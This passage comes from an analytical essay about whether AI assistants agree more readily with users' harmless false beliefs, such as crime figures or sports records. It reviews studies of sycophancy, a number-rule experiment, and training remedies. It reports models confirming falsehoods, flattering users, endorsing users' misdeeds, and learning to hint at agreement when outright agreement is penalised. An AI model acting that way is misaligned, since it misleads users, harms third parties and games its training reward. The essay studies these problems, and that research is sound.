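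Assistants might also treat subjects differently even without training on approval. People often let a friend's harmless mistake pass but speak up when the friend is about to lose money, and a model that learns from their writing could pick up the same habit. To separate this from the effect of preference training, a researcher would have to measure agreement with false beliefs at different stakes before and after preference training. The released copies of these three models allow this comparison because they differ by one stage of training at a time.

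## Whether current models agree more on low-stakes topics

The last step of the prediction, how finished assistants behave, is the easiest to observe. A researcher can send a model false claims about different subjects and count how often it agrees. If the prediction is right, models should agree more often with Colin's claim that crime rose than with Ruth's claim that her bank charges no fee. Several teams have compared subjects, but most were mainly studying something else, and the subjects they chose differ in other ways besides how much an error would harm the user.

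### Hobbies, relationships and health

The result that best fits the prediction comes from *Ask Don't Tell*, a February 2026 paper by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Researchers wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each one as something a user might assert, either plainly, as a belief or as a firm conviction. Two AI graders scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. The models were more sycophantic in reply to messages about hobbies and relationships than to messages about medicine and mental health. AISI suggests that models may have stronger safeguards on the more serious subjects.

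The subject made only a small difference, however. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to assertions with the same content scored 24 percentage points higher. Replies also became more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain. The choice of model mattered more than the subject, and the choice of grader mattered even more.

In everyday use, an assistant could be more sycophantic about some subjects just because users phrase their messages about them differently. A user will probably ask whether their bank charges a fee, but may state that crime rose. Suppose that 80% of messages about crime are assertions, compared with 30% of messages about bank fees, and that replies to assertions score 24 points higher for sycophancy than replies to questions. Replies about crime would then score 12 points higher on average than replies about bank fees, even if the model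 treated the two subjects identically.

AISI's prompts also had no clearly correct answer. Someone who says she should give up the piano isn't wrong in the way Colin is, so a model that agrees with her hasn't confirmed a falsehood.

Anthropic used one of its models to grade about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so the average rate across all other subjects was about 7%.

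These differences don't match the stakes, since someone who leaves her partner on an assistant's advice may lose a great deal. Relationships and spirituality are alike in that Claude can't check the user's account against any record, and in a quarrel it has only one side of the story.

Anthropic also points to pushback from users, who disputed Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At these rates, though, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy about relationships by only about half a percentage point.

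### Matters of taste

A model that agrees with a user who prefers cats to dogs may tell every user that cats are better. To check for this, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with both sides of 25 topics in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. The model was prompted to answer like a friend in casual conversation. It agreed that cats are better than dogs and also that dogs are better than cats. It did the same for tea and coffee, summer and winter, and a few other pairs. On the seven topics where it usually agreed with both sides, it agreed 93% of the time on average. But it agreed with plainly false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time.

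A mistake about the shape of the Earth is as harmless to most people as a poor choice between tea and coffee, so the stakes don't explain this contrast. The questions differ in that only the first has a right answer. The casual prompt may also have contributed. Buchan notes that agreement with both sides looks more like compliance caused by the prompt than a stable opinion.

Agreement about tastes also seems easier to reduce. Buchan used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity, to make the model disagree more. Agreement on the seven two-sided topics fell by 89% and agreement with well-established truths by only 14%, although both had started above 90%. So a model's readiness to share a user's tastes is weak evidence of whether it would confirm a false belief.

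### Telling a model what depends on the answer

A fairer test keeps the kind of question the same and varies the stakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this by sending 3,298 messages from invented users to 14 models, with and without a paragraph describing the user. Adding the description raised inappropriate agreement by 6.94 percentage points at medium stakes and 6.99 points at high stakes. The rise was larger at high stakes for four models, including GPT-5.2, and smaller for three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

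This comparison measures how much the description increased agreement, so a model could agree less often at high stakes and still show the same increase. As in the team's experiment with AI judges, none of the messages had low stakes. The user's attitude made a much larger difference than the description did. Without a description, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed to welcome it.

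*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on about 42,600 harmless trivia and science questions. Each question came with an answer suggested by the user. In some prompts, the user added that the reply was for "a very important project", and in others that they were just curious. These additions changed the models' accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. When users presented a wrong answer as a view they shared with the model, writing "we think", accuracy fell 29 points below its level without any suggestion.

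In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, remarks about stakes likewise made almost no difference to how much less accurate the warm models were. Models' answers therefore seem to change little when a user says how much depends on them. But the prediction that models agree more on low-stakes topics could still be true. A model that learned from approval could have learned that agreement earns a reward in conversations about crime, without weighing the consequences of each error. Only a comparison between subjects would then reveal the pattern.

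*PersistBench* (2026) compares sycophancy across subjects when assistants have stored the user's beliefs in long-term memory. The models were sycophantic in 98.6% of financial prompts, about 93% of cultural and ideological ones, and 88.9% of health ones. Errors about money or health can be very harmful to the user. If models agreed more on low-stakes topics, both rates should therefore be lower than the rate for culture and ideology, but only the health rate was. However, the models were sycophantic so often on every subject that there was little room for a difference to appear.

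### False beliefs about medicine

Models sometimes give in to users' false claims even in medicine, where a wrong answer can kill. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions in 1.2 million trials. The models endorsed a false claim in 2.5% of trials when it was in the user's first message, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. The second rate ranged from 0.4% to 14.1% across models.

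Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, found higher rates. They gave nine models 1,391 descriptions of symptoms and had another model play a patient who insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without mentioning new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the right one. For close alternatives, the rates were 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which people can use without paying.

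Some of this may be instability rather than agreement. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about close alternatives, usually to something the patient hadn't suggested. Patients who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the models' diagnoses more often than most patients who named one. If a model abandons its first answer whenever someone doubts it, it will sometimes arrive at the patient's preferred diagnosis by chance.

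Neither team tested harmless claims, so their results can't show whether models agree more readily about trivia than about medicine. Seo and colleagues found that models abandoned a correct answer 19.5% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one, but this figure isn't directly comparable with Ping and colleagues' 2.5%. Seo's team required an answer of a single word or phrase, with no reasoning, and included a model with only 1 billion parameters, while the smallest model in the medical study had 24 billion. The medical results also range from 2.5% to 32.1% depending on how researchers ran the test, a wider range than the gap between the two studies.

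The medical studies are more useful for explaining why models agree, because they vary other factors while staying within one dangerous subject. Insisting on a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient whether the diagnosis is plausible or absurd. Yet when the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted the diagnosis and GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 2.8% of the time. In Ping and colleagues' trials, supplying the verified answer reduced agreement with a false claim in the first message from 3.7% to 1.3%. Most models therefore agree less when a falsehood is easier to recognise, even though the stakes are just as high. Gemma-3-27B is an exception, as it accepted the invented disease in half of the conversations.

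Ping and colleagues also found that sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models. After a challenge, the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times higher for an especially troublesome question than an average one, and 5.6 times higher for an especially sycophantic model than an average one. A researcher who compares two subjects using a few dozen questions on each could therefore find a large difference that comes from her choice of questions.

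### When agreement harms someone else

The studies so far concern what the user could lose. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) covers cases where another person would lose if the assistant agreed with the user. Ben Natan and Tsur took 100 questions about common misconceptions, such as how many ribs people have, and told models from 2024 and 2025 that the user and a friend had bet on the answer. If the model wrongly named the user as the winner, the friend would lose the bet. In other prompts, the user just asked "Am I right?", and nobody else was affected.

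All four models were sycophantic when agreement harmed nobody else. When the user had bet against a friend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large overcorrected and favoured the friend more than the facts justified. The bets also presented both answers, and all four models tended to favour whichever came last. To allow for this, the researchers varied the order and also tested bets between two of the user's friends.

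Training on users' approval doesn't easily explain the overcorrection, because a user who has made a bet has more reason than usual to approve of a model that agrees with him. The two models may instead have learned something about fairness from other training. That lesson might not help the people Colin's belief could harm, because his message doesn't mention the other voters who would live under a bad crime policy, whereas the prompt about the bet does mention the friend.

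### Why harmless subjects might attract more agreement

If a careful study found that assistants agree with Colin more often than with Ruth, users' approval would be only one possible explanation, because harmless subjects tend to differ from dangerous ones in other ways.

Models may have learned less about the harmless subjects, or there may be no evidence that could settle the question. The medical results suggest that these differences affect how often models agree with users, and training also changes a model's answers less when it already gives the right one with high confidence. Many harmless subjects are matters of taste, on which agreement is often just politeness.

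Developers may also have done more safety training on dangerous subjects. Anthropic, for example, worked on relationship advice because it found the largest number of sycophantic conversations there. It trained newer models on invented relationship problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on that subject. A developer that concentrated on medicine instead could create a gap in sycophancy between medicine and hobbies, even if users did nothing to cause it. But the newer models also improved on other subjects, which suggests that the effects of this kind of training can spread, though Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the models.

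A fifth explanation is that models give too much weight to a user's claim as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They added a false claim to exam questions that the models could answer correctly, and varied the claim's source. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, the models more often followed the source.

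They also told the models sometimes that the user would see the answer, and sometimes that only a private grader would. The user's false belief influenced the models about equally either way. A model that agreed to please the user at that moment should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. But two points favour the older explanation. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and training on approval could have created a habit of agreeing that persists when nobody is there to approve.

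The explanations lead to different predictions about harmless false claims that are easy to check, such as a wrong sports record or a historical myth.

| Why a model might agree more on harmless subjects | What it should do with a false sports record or historical myth | What should change how often it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Users rewarded agreement where errors did them no harm | Confirm it if the user would enjoy being right | The comfort value of the claim and the user's private cost of error |
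| It knows less about these subjects, or can't check them | Correct it if it knows the answer | How well it knows the answer |
| Many of these subjects are matters of taste | Correct it | Whether the question has a right answer |
| Safety training concentrated on dangerous subjects | Confirm it more often than a medical falsehood, whether or not it is comforting | Which subjects the developer trained on |
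| It treats the user's claim as strong evidence | Confirm it if it is unsure | How sure the model is and how reliable the source seems |

### False claims that are harmless and easy to check

Seo and colleagues' trivia questions are the largest set of such claims. The researchers graded each question's difficulty by how many of three other models answered it correctly. The table shows how often, in per cent, the 14 models abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one.

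| Subject | All questions | Hardest questions | Easiest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 25.6 | 47.2 | 13.1 |
| Arts and entertainment | 24.6 | 47.3 | 15.5 |
| People and biography | 23.6 | 48.4 | 15.7 |
| Politics and society | 18.5 | 40.7 | 11.3 |
| Science and technology | 15.5 | 47.2 | 10.9 |
| Geography | 14.9 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| History | 12.9 | 41.5 | 9.1 |

The models gave in twice as often on sports as on history, although a wrong answer about either would do most people no harm. This was partly because the sports questions were harder. Among questions of similar difficulty, the gap between sports and history was between 4 and 11 percentage points. Difficulty made a much larger difference. Averaged across subjects, the models gave in 44% of the time on the hardest questions and 12% of the time on the easiest. This fits the explanations based on what the model knows.

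Even on the easiest questions, the models accepted roughly one false claim in eight. Comforting users can't be the direct reason, because another AI model invented most of the wrong answers and users would have no particular wish for them to be true. The models may have a general habit of agreeing, perhaps learned from users' approval on other subjects or from something else. Results on politics weren't unusual, but there were only 119 political questions, and they were ordinary trivia rather than partisan disputes.

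Buchan's topics included six common misconceptions, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains. The model usually agreed with both sides on just one of them, which was about sugar, although the same casual prompt led it to agree with both cat lovers and dog lovers. One would expect this if models agree with users on harmless subjects mainly when those subjects are matters of taste. But a model that doesn't accept both sides may still accept the false one, and testing one small model on six misconceptions can't settle the question.

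Evidence can also correct students' misconceptions, though a student who keeps one may lose marks. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports that AI tutors were sycophantic in 17.5% of cases in chemistry, 16.9% in economics and 10.4% in biology. These differences have no obvious connection with what students stand to lose. Within each subject, a few families of misconceptions accounted for most of the sycophancy, much as a few questions did in medicine. Grading was also less reliable in economics, where the AI judges disagreed in 15.2% of cases, than in biology (8.6%).

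In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao on 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese searches, with and without a user's stated belief. The questions covered ten topics, including health and technology. The effects of topic differed between models, with no consistent pattern, whereas all three should have kept their correct answers more reliably on health than on lighter topics if models were firmer where errors are dangerous.

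The model's uncertainty again seems to have mattered more than the topic. Liu and colleagues repeated the test ten times on 100 of the questions. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen adopted the user's wrong answer on about 6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but on about 40% of those where it had said it was uncertain.

The most recent commercial models in these studies differ greatly on questions of this kind. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models changed their answer to an exam question when the user suggested a different one. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. In half of these cases the user was right, so the figures measure openness to correction as well as sycophancy. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. The gap between these two models, both from one company, is far larger than any difference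 between subjects in Seo and colleagues' results. Opus 5 might therefore correct Colin more often than Sonnet 5 would, but also be slower to accept his correction when he is right.

### Keeping the claim and changing the user

None of these tests measures whether a model is more willing to confirm a harmless falsehood when the user would enjoy hearing it. A researcher could test this by keeping the false claim the same and changing only who makes it. For example, both Colin and a supporter of the president could say that crime rose. The claim would be equally false and easy to check in either case, but only Colin would be pleased to have it confirmed. Sports records would work too, because a fan wants his own team to hold the record and a rival's fan doesn't. If training for approval has made models indulge comforting beliefs, they should agree more with Colin and with the fan whose team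 is falsely credited with the record.

The researcher could similarly vary how much the user would lose by being wrong. Suppose Ruth is about to send money and says that her bank doesn't charge for transfers. Another customer says the same thing only to win an argument about which bank is best. The prediction is that the model will agree more readily with the second customer, who loses nothing if the claim is false. But safety training might produce the same difference by teaching the model to be careful with people who are about to spend money. Comparing copies of the model from before and after preference training would separate the two explanations only if the developer did the safety training at a different stage.

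## Training signals that reward accuracy where users have no reason to

Developers can train assistants on more than users' approval. But if Colin loses nothing by being wrong about crime, it isn't obvious that developers should go to the trouble of training assistants to correct him.

### Whether harmless errors matter

There is a good case for humouring Colin. He enjoys hearing that crime rose, and the mistake will probably never cost him money. If he is only cheering for his side, agreeing with him doesn't mislead him either. The case is stronger for a football fan who thinks his team holds a scoring record that belongs to a rival. His mistake harms nobody, and he will be happier until someone corrects him.

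Unlike the fan's belief, Colin's can harm other people. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan compares such errors to air pollution. A driver might pay a tenth of a cent to be rid of his own exhaust fumes. If 999,999 strangers breathe the same fumes and dislike them as much, his driving does $1,000 of harm, a million times what it does to him. When all million people drive, each suffers $1,000 worth of pollution and could avoid only a tenth of a cent of it by not driving.

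Voting on a false belief works the same way. In the earlier example, a mistaken vote cost Colin a tenth of a cent on average, because it had a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Suppose the better candidate's victory would also be worth an average of $100 to each of 100 million other people. Colin's mistake then costs them $1,000 in total. This overstates the harm an agreeable assistant does, since Colin already dislikes the president and might vote the same way if he knew the figures. If the belief changes only one such vote in a hundred, the expected harm is $10, which is still probably more than one pleasant answer is worth to him.

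Caplan argues that the public's errors tend to run in the same direction, so they matter more than they would if they cancelled out, with as many people overestimating crime as underestimating it. In one survey he cites, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and only 14% named Social Security. A sycophantic assistant can do harm without creating such errors, because it removes a chance for people to discover them. Caplan concludes that societies should leave less to voters and more to markets, but one can reject that remedy and still accept that a voter's error harms other people far more than it harms the voter.

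The harm to others is more direct in personal quarrels. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. A user who hears that he behaved well may feel better and never apologize to the person he wronged.

Colin may also act on his belief later, when a mistake would harm him. On Caplan's account, he would then re-examine it, but only if he noticed that the situation had changed. Suppose he moves house and pays $20,000 extra to avoid a neighbourhood he wrongly thinks has become dangerous. He is less likely to check the figures if an assistant has already agreed with him a dozen times.

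### How agreement makes people surer

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people's confidence. They gave 557 people the example 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the hidden rule for sequences of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, people told a chatbot their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence.

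| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As GPT-5.1 normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw unbiased examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. They also became much less confident, which was usually justified.

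Suppose a woman gives a 70% chance to the rule "even numbers that go up by two" and 30% to "any even numbers". She thinks that if any even numbers were allowed, a random example would go up by two only one time in ten. The chatbot then shows her 8-10-12. If she treats this as a random example, her confidence in the first rule rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 96%. But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, and would have done so under either rule, so her confidence should stay at 70%.

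Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the evidence people start with, and d₁ an example chosen to fit their guess. If people guess each rule in proportion to how likely they think it is, then on average

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

so the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth. Meanwhile each person grows more certain of whatever she happened to guess. Nobody has to be a wishful thinker for this to happen.

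The experiment has limits. Batista and Griffiths call the task abstract and low-stakes, and participants had no reason to hope for one rule over another. People in the random group were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those whose chatbot fitted examples to their guesses). Contradiction did not clearly help, since the difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could be due to chance. A representative sample of the evidence did help, so a developer would be wrong to reward an assistant merely for disagreeing.

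The chatbot that fitted examples to people's guesses used only examples that followed the true rule, so a fact-checker would have found no errors. Chandra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating users who reason perfectly from what a chatbot tells them. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, neither factual guardrails on the chatbot nor warnings to the users solved the problem.

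### The market for rationalisations

Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, explains why people might want one-sided evidence. They can't believe something just because they would like to, so they need reasons that look convincing. When many people want the same belief, others can earn money, attention or status by supplying those reasons. Williams compares the suppliers to defence lawyers and thinks much partisan media works this way. The suppliers rarely need to lie. For example, newspapers with mostly Democratic readers give more space to Republican scandals, and papers with mostly Republican readers do the opposite, though every story may be accurate.

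Williams's article appeared before ChatGPT, but an assistant could supply arguments for a belief unusually easily. It can build a case for a belief that only one user holds, while a columnist needs thousands of readers who share the belief. The user can reward the assistant with a thumbs-up and repeat the arguments to his friends. If the assistant declines to make the case, he can ask another company's assistant.

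Williams calls the account speculative. People may also choose sources that agree with them because they trust those sources, as Peterson and Iyengar's participants seemed to. Williams replies that some partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side, which someone who only wanted the truth wouldn't do.

Williams has since become more hopeful about assistants. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes a later essay in which he says that social media moved influence away from experts and that language models move it back. This is compatible with his earlier view, because an assistant can supply either expert opinion or excuses, and what its developer rewards will help determine which it supplies.

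### What could replace the user's interest in being right

Ruth has a reason to want accuracy, at least if she realises that her $35 is at risk. For Colin, the incentive has to come from somewhere else, and the table lists eight methods that developers could use to provide it.

| Method | Where the pressure for accuracy comes from | Does it work when error is free to the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay raters for accuracy | The rater's bonus | Yes, if raters can find the answer |
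| Use raters who didn't write the prompt | The rater's distance from the belief | For personal beliefs, less so for widely shared ones |
| Ask for ratings after the consequences | The user's own loss | No |
| Reward checkable answers | A comparison with the record | Yes, where there is a record |
| Penalise agreement with false beliefs | A deduction from the reward | Yes, if the developer sets it separately for these subjects |
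| Audit the preference data | The removal of misleading comparisons | Yes, if auditors examine low-stakes claims |
| Train on written principles | An AI judge that applies them | Yes, if they value truth for its own sake |
| Rewrite statements as questions | The absence of the user's opinion | Yes |

### Paying raters, or choosing different ones

A bonus for accuracy gives the rater a personal reason to get the answer right, which Colin lacks. In political surveys, small payments for accuracy removed much of the gap between partisans' answers, so a bonus might also stop a rater who shares Colin's politics from choosing the answer they both like.

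The developer can pay the bonus only on questions whose answers it knows. If it knew all the answers, it could train the assistant on them directly and wouldn't need raters. But it could mix some questions with known answers in with the others. If one question in twenty is a test and raters can't tell which, a bonus of $3.40 for each correct judgment on a test question makes accuracy worth an average of 17 cents a question, about what respondents in the 2008 survey stood to gain.

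Money doesn't help raters who have no way to work out the answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people judging an AI model's answers to difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model was right three times out of four. In the first study, telling half of the 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people followed the model. This was a weak test, because the bonus depended on whether the model became more accurate on similar questions by imitating a participant's way of questioning it, not on whether the participant got the answers right.

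In the second study, 106 freelancers read the model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The first 67 earned $17.50 a question whatever they concluded. The other 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer. People who researched unaided were 74% accurate with or without the bonus. Those who also received research suggestions from the model were 72% accurate without it and 75% with it. Recchia and colleagues also changed the instructions between the groups and didn't assign people to them at random, so the comparison can't rule out some benefit from the bonus. Still, $15 is a lot for one judgment, and the people offered it were no more accurate than the 75% they would have reached by accepting everything the model told them.

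These people had no preference about which answer was true. Paying raters should help more when they could easily find the truth but would rather not, as with crime figures. On harder questions, showing them the best case for each answer may help. In the first study, people who read arguments for both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong, though not more accurate overall.

A developer could instead ask someone other than Colin to rate the answers he receives. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy. It should help most with beliefs that comfort only the person asking, since a stranger gets no pleasure from hearing that Colin's poem is brilliant or that he was right to shout at his sister.

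But a stranger may well share his politics. Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the confirming answer 70% of the time, and everyone else does so 40% of the time. If believers rate their own conversations, the confirming answer wins 70% of the comparisons. If half the raters hold the belief, it wins 55%, so training still favours it. Raters chosen only from the opposing party might reward an assistant for contradicting Colin when he was right. Using only the comparisons on which raters from both parties agree would be safer. No choice of raters will help much with a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

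### Ratings after the consequences

Ruth might like the answer "no charge" tonight and feel differently once the bank takes her $40. *RLHS* (2025) describes a training method in which the judge sees an answer's likely consequences before scoring it. In one experiment, people consulted an assistant about a purchase, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. They rated their satisfaction again after learning more about how the choice had turned out.

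People whose assistant had learned from hindsight were more satisfied at the second rating than those whose assistant had learned from immediate reactions. The hindsight group's first ratings also reflected how good the purchase was for them. *RLHS* found no clear relationship between the two in the other group.

Colin would have no consequences to report, so a month later he would be as pleased with the answer as he was at first. The developer could show him the crime figures and ask him to rate the answer again, but his new rating would show only whether he minds that the assistant misled him.

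Delayed ratings could even create the predicted pattern. When users don't know that they are wrong, immediate ratings reward the assistant for misleading both Ruth and Colin. Delayed ratings would remove the reward only for misleading Ruth. An assistant trained on them might learn to be careful about bank fees while continuing to indulge people's false beliefs about crime.

### Rewards from checkable answers

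A program that checks an answer against the official crime figures gives the same reward whoever asked the question. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours agreement with false beliefs, the developer has specified it incorrectly. Training on checkable answers is therefore the most direct remedy for false beliefs about crime rates, sports records and historical dates, even when users would lose nothing by being wrong.

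Training questions should include users' mistakes, because a model trained only on neutral questions may still abandon the right answer when a user disagrees. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and found that they endorsed false sums to match a user's opinion, even when they could identify the sums as false. Further training on artificial examples reduced this, and worked best when the examples excluded claims that the model couldn't assess on its own.

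Many comforting beliefs, such as "he made the country less safe", have no single answer to check. Even "crime rose under him" can be checked only once someone has chosen the dates and the type of crime. A program that looks only at the final verdict will also miss a biased selection of facts. An assistant could correctly tell Colin that crime fell, then write four paragraphs about the cities where it rose. As in the number game, each statement would be true, but he would end up more confident in his false belief.

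### Penalties and audits

A penalty for confirming false beliefs doesn't depend on what the user could lose, so it could apply to Colin as well as Ruth. The developer needs some way to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a measurement of the assistant's internal activity. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made answers less sycophantic. A document on the withdrawn GPT-4o update, cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), also describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

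Detectors make mistakes, and optimisation tends to exploit them. If an outright "yes" is penalised, the assistant may learn to hint at yes instead. Shapira and colleagues note that a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement.

A penalty can also fail on subjects where errors don't harm the user. Calculating one for every prompt would take too much computing power, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false beliefs, just large enough to stop average agreement from rising. In the earlier worked example, training raised agreement from 30% to 54% where errors were harmless to the user and cut it from 30% to 5% where they were harmful. With equal numbers of each, the average after training is slightly below 30%. The required penalty is therefore zero, and Colin hears as much agreement as he would have without it. To prevent this, the developer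 would have to set a separate penalty for subjects where errors are harmless to the user.

Rewarding accuracy requires an audit of the preference data. Auditors would sort comparisons by whether the user's claim was true and by what depended on it, then remove those in which an answer won by confirming a false claim. They would have to sort carefully, because preference data often rewards agreement most strongly where agreement is appropriate, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. Discarding every comparison that the more agreeable answer won would teach the assistant to contradict users who were right.

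Auditors will also disagree about some cases. Li and colleagues had three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, label 48 conversations as sycophantic, not sycophantic or unclear. Pairs of labelers agreed 86% of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.67. Alpha was only 0.46 for judgments of whether the user had given the assistant a cue to agree with.

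An auditor with limited time would probably start with claims labelled high-stakes, where a wrong answer could injure the user. Colin's belief would then be among the last checked. Adding a label for harm to other people would move claims about crime up the list and rightly leave the fan's claim about a scoring record at the bottom.

### Written principles

Developers also write rules for how an assistant should behave and train it to follow them, often by having an AI judge score its answers. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this approach, because rules don't have to reproduce raters' biases.

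A rule can require accuracy whatever the user has at stake. Anthropic's 2026 constitution asks Claude to avoid even white lies. That rule covers Colin better than the constitution's warning about users' long-term interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public guidelines for its models, says that the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. Both standards apply even when a mistake would be harmless.

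However, these documents also call for tact, kindness and respect for users' choices, and a judge has to balance such aims against accuracy. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubric for social harmony, such aims outweighed accuracy. A judge is especially likely to favor them if accuracy is justified in the principles only as a means to the user's welfare, because correcting Colin does nothing for his welfare. It would help to state explicitly that the assistant should answer factual questions accurately even if a wrong answer would harm nobody.

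### Rewriting statements as questions

AISI tested a method of rewriting a user's statement as a question before answering it. For example, "Crime went up under him" might become "Did crime rise or fall under him?" In one version, a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question, so the answering model didn't receive the user's opinion. In the other, a single model did both steps. Both versions reduced sycophancy much more than an instruction not to be sycophantic, and the version with a separate model worked best.

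This method needs no raters, no list of right answers and no judgment about stakes. It changes only the prompt, but a developer could also use it to produce a training signal by asking the assistant the neutral question, then rewarding the assistant for giving Colin the same facts in reply to his original message.

Rewriting can remove evidence along with the user's opinion. If Colin mentions a police report that supports his claim, the rewritten version may leave it out. Rewriting also can't correct a model that gets the neutral question wrong. AISI tested single messages about matters with no clearly correct answer, so its results don't show how well rewriting would work on factual errors or in long conversations.

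*SWAY* (2026) tested a related method, in which the model first considers how it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, while a direct instruction against sycophancy had no effect on some and made others worse. The method overcorrected Claude Haiku, which already leaned slightly against users' views and then leaned further.

### Paternalism and lost customers

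Colin could object that his opinions are none of the developer's business. Caplan partly agrees. He thinks people should usually be free to make mistakes that harm only themselves, but that voters' mistakes are different because they affect everyone.

The fan is free to hold his belief about the scoring record, but that doesn't oblige an assistant to agree with it. If he asks who holds the record, an accurate answer leaves him just as free, while a false one makes it harder for him to decide for himself. The objection is stronger against corrections that nobody requested. For example, if he wants help with a birthday toast that calls his team the greatest in history, he doesn't need the assistant to dispute the claim using league tables.

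Rewarding accuracy also depends on who decides what is accurate. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* reports Williams's view that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that reliance on language models might make a society's opinions less varied. Rewards based on official records or expert judgment can reproduce their errors. Assistants should therefore say how strong the evidence is and change their answers when users bring better evidence, because resisting Colin when he is right is no more accurate than giving in to his mistakes.

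Developers may worry more about losing customers. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would be more likely to return to an AI that took their side, although people making paid decisions slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. Gentler wording might help. Caplan says he doesn't persuade his students with "I'm right, you're wrong, change" and does better by telling them that the people outside the classroom are wrong. An assistant shouldn't replace one kind of flattery with another, but it could point out that Colin can accept the crime figures and still dislike the president. Williams cites research in which people who accepted a fact-checker's correction supported their party as much as before.

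If Colin still leaves for a more agreeable assistant, nothing will happen to make him regret it. Ruth may eventually notice the charge on her bank statement and stop trusting the assistant that missed it. Competition can therefore discourage developers from misleading people like Ruth, but gives them little reason to correct people like Colin. Caplan observes that when private choices pollute the air, most people want a tax or a common standard, not more competition. A comparable measure for assistants would be a public test of how often each one confirms false beliefs that harm others but not the user.
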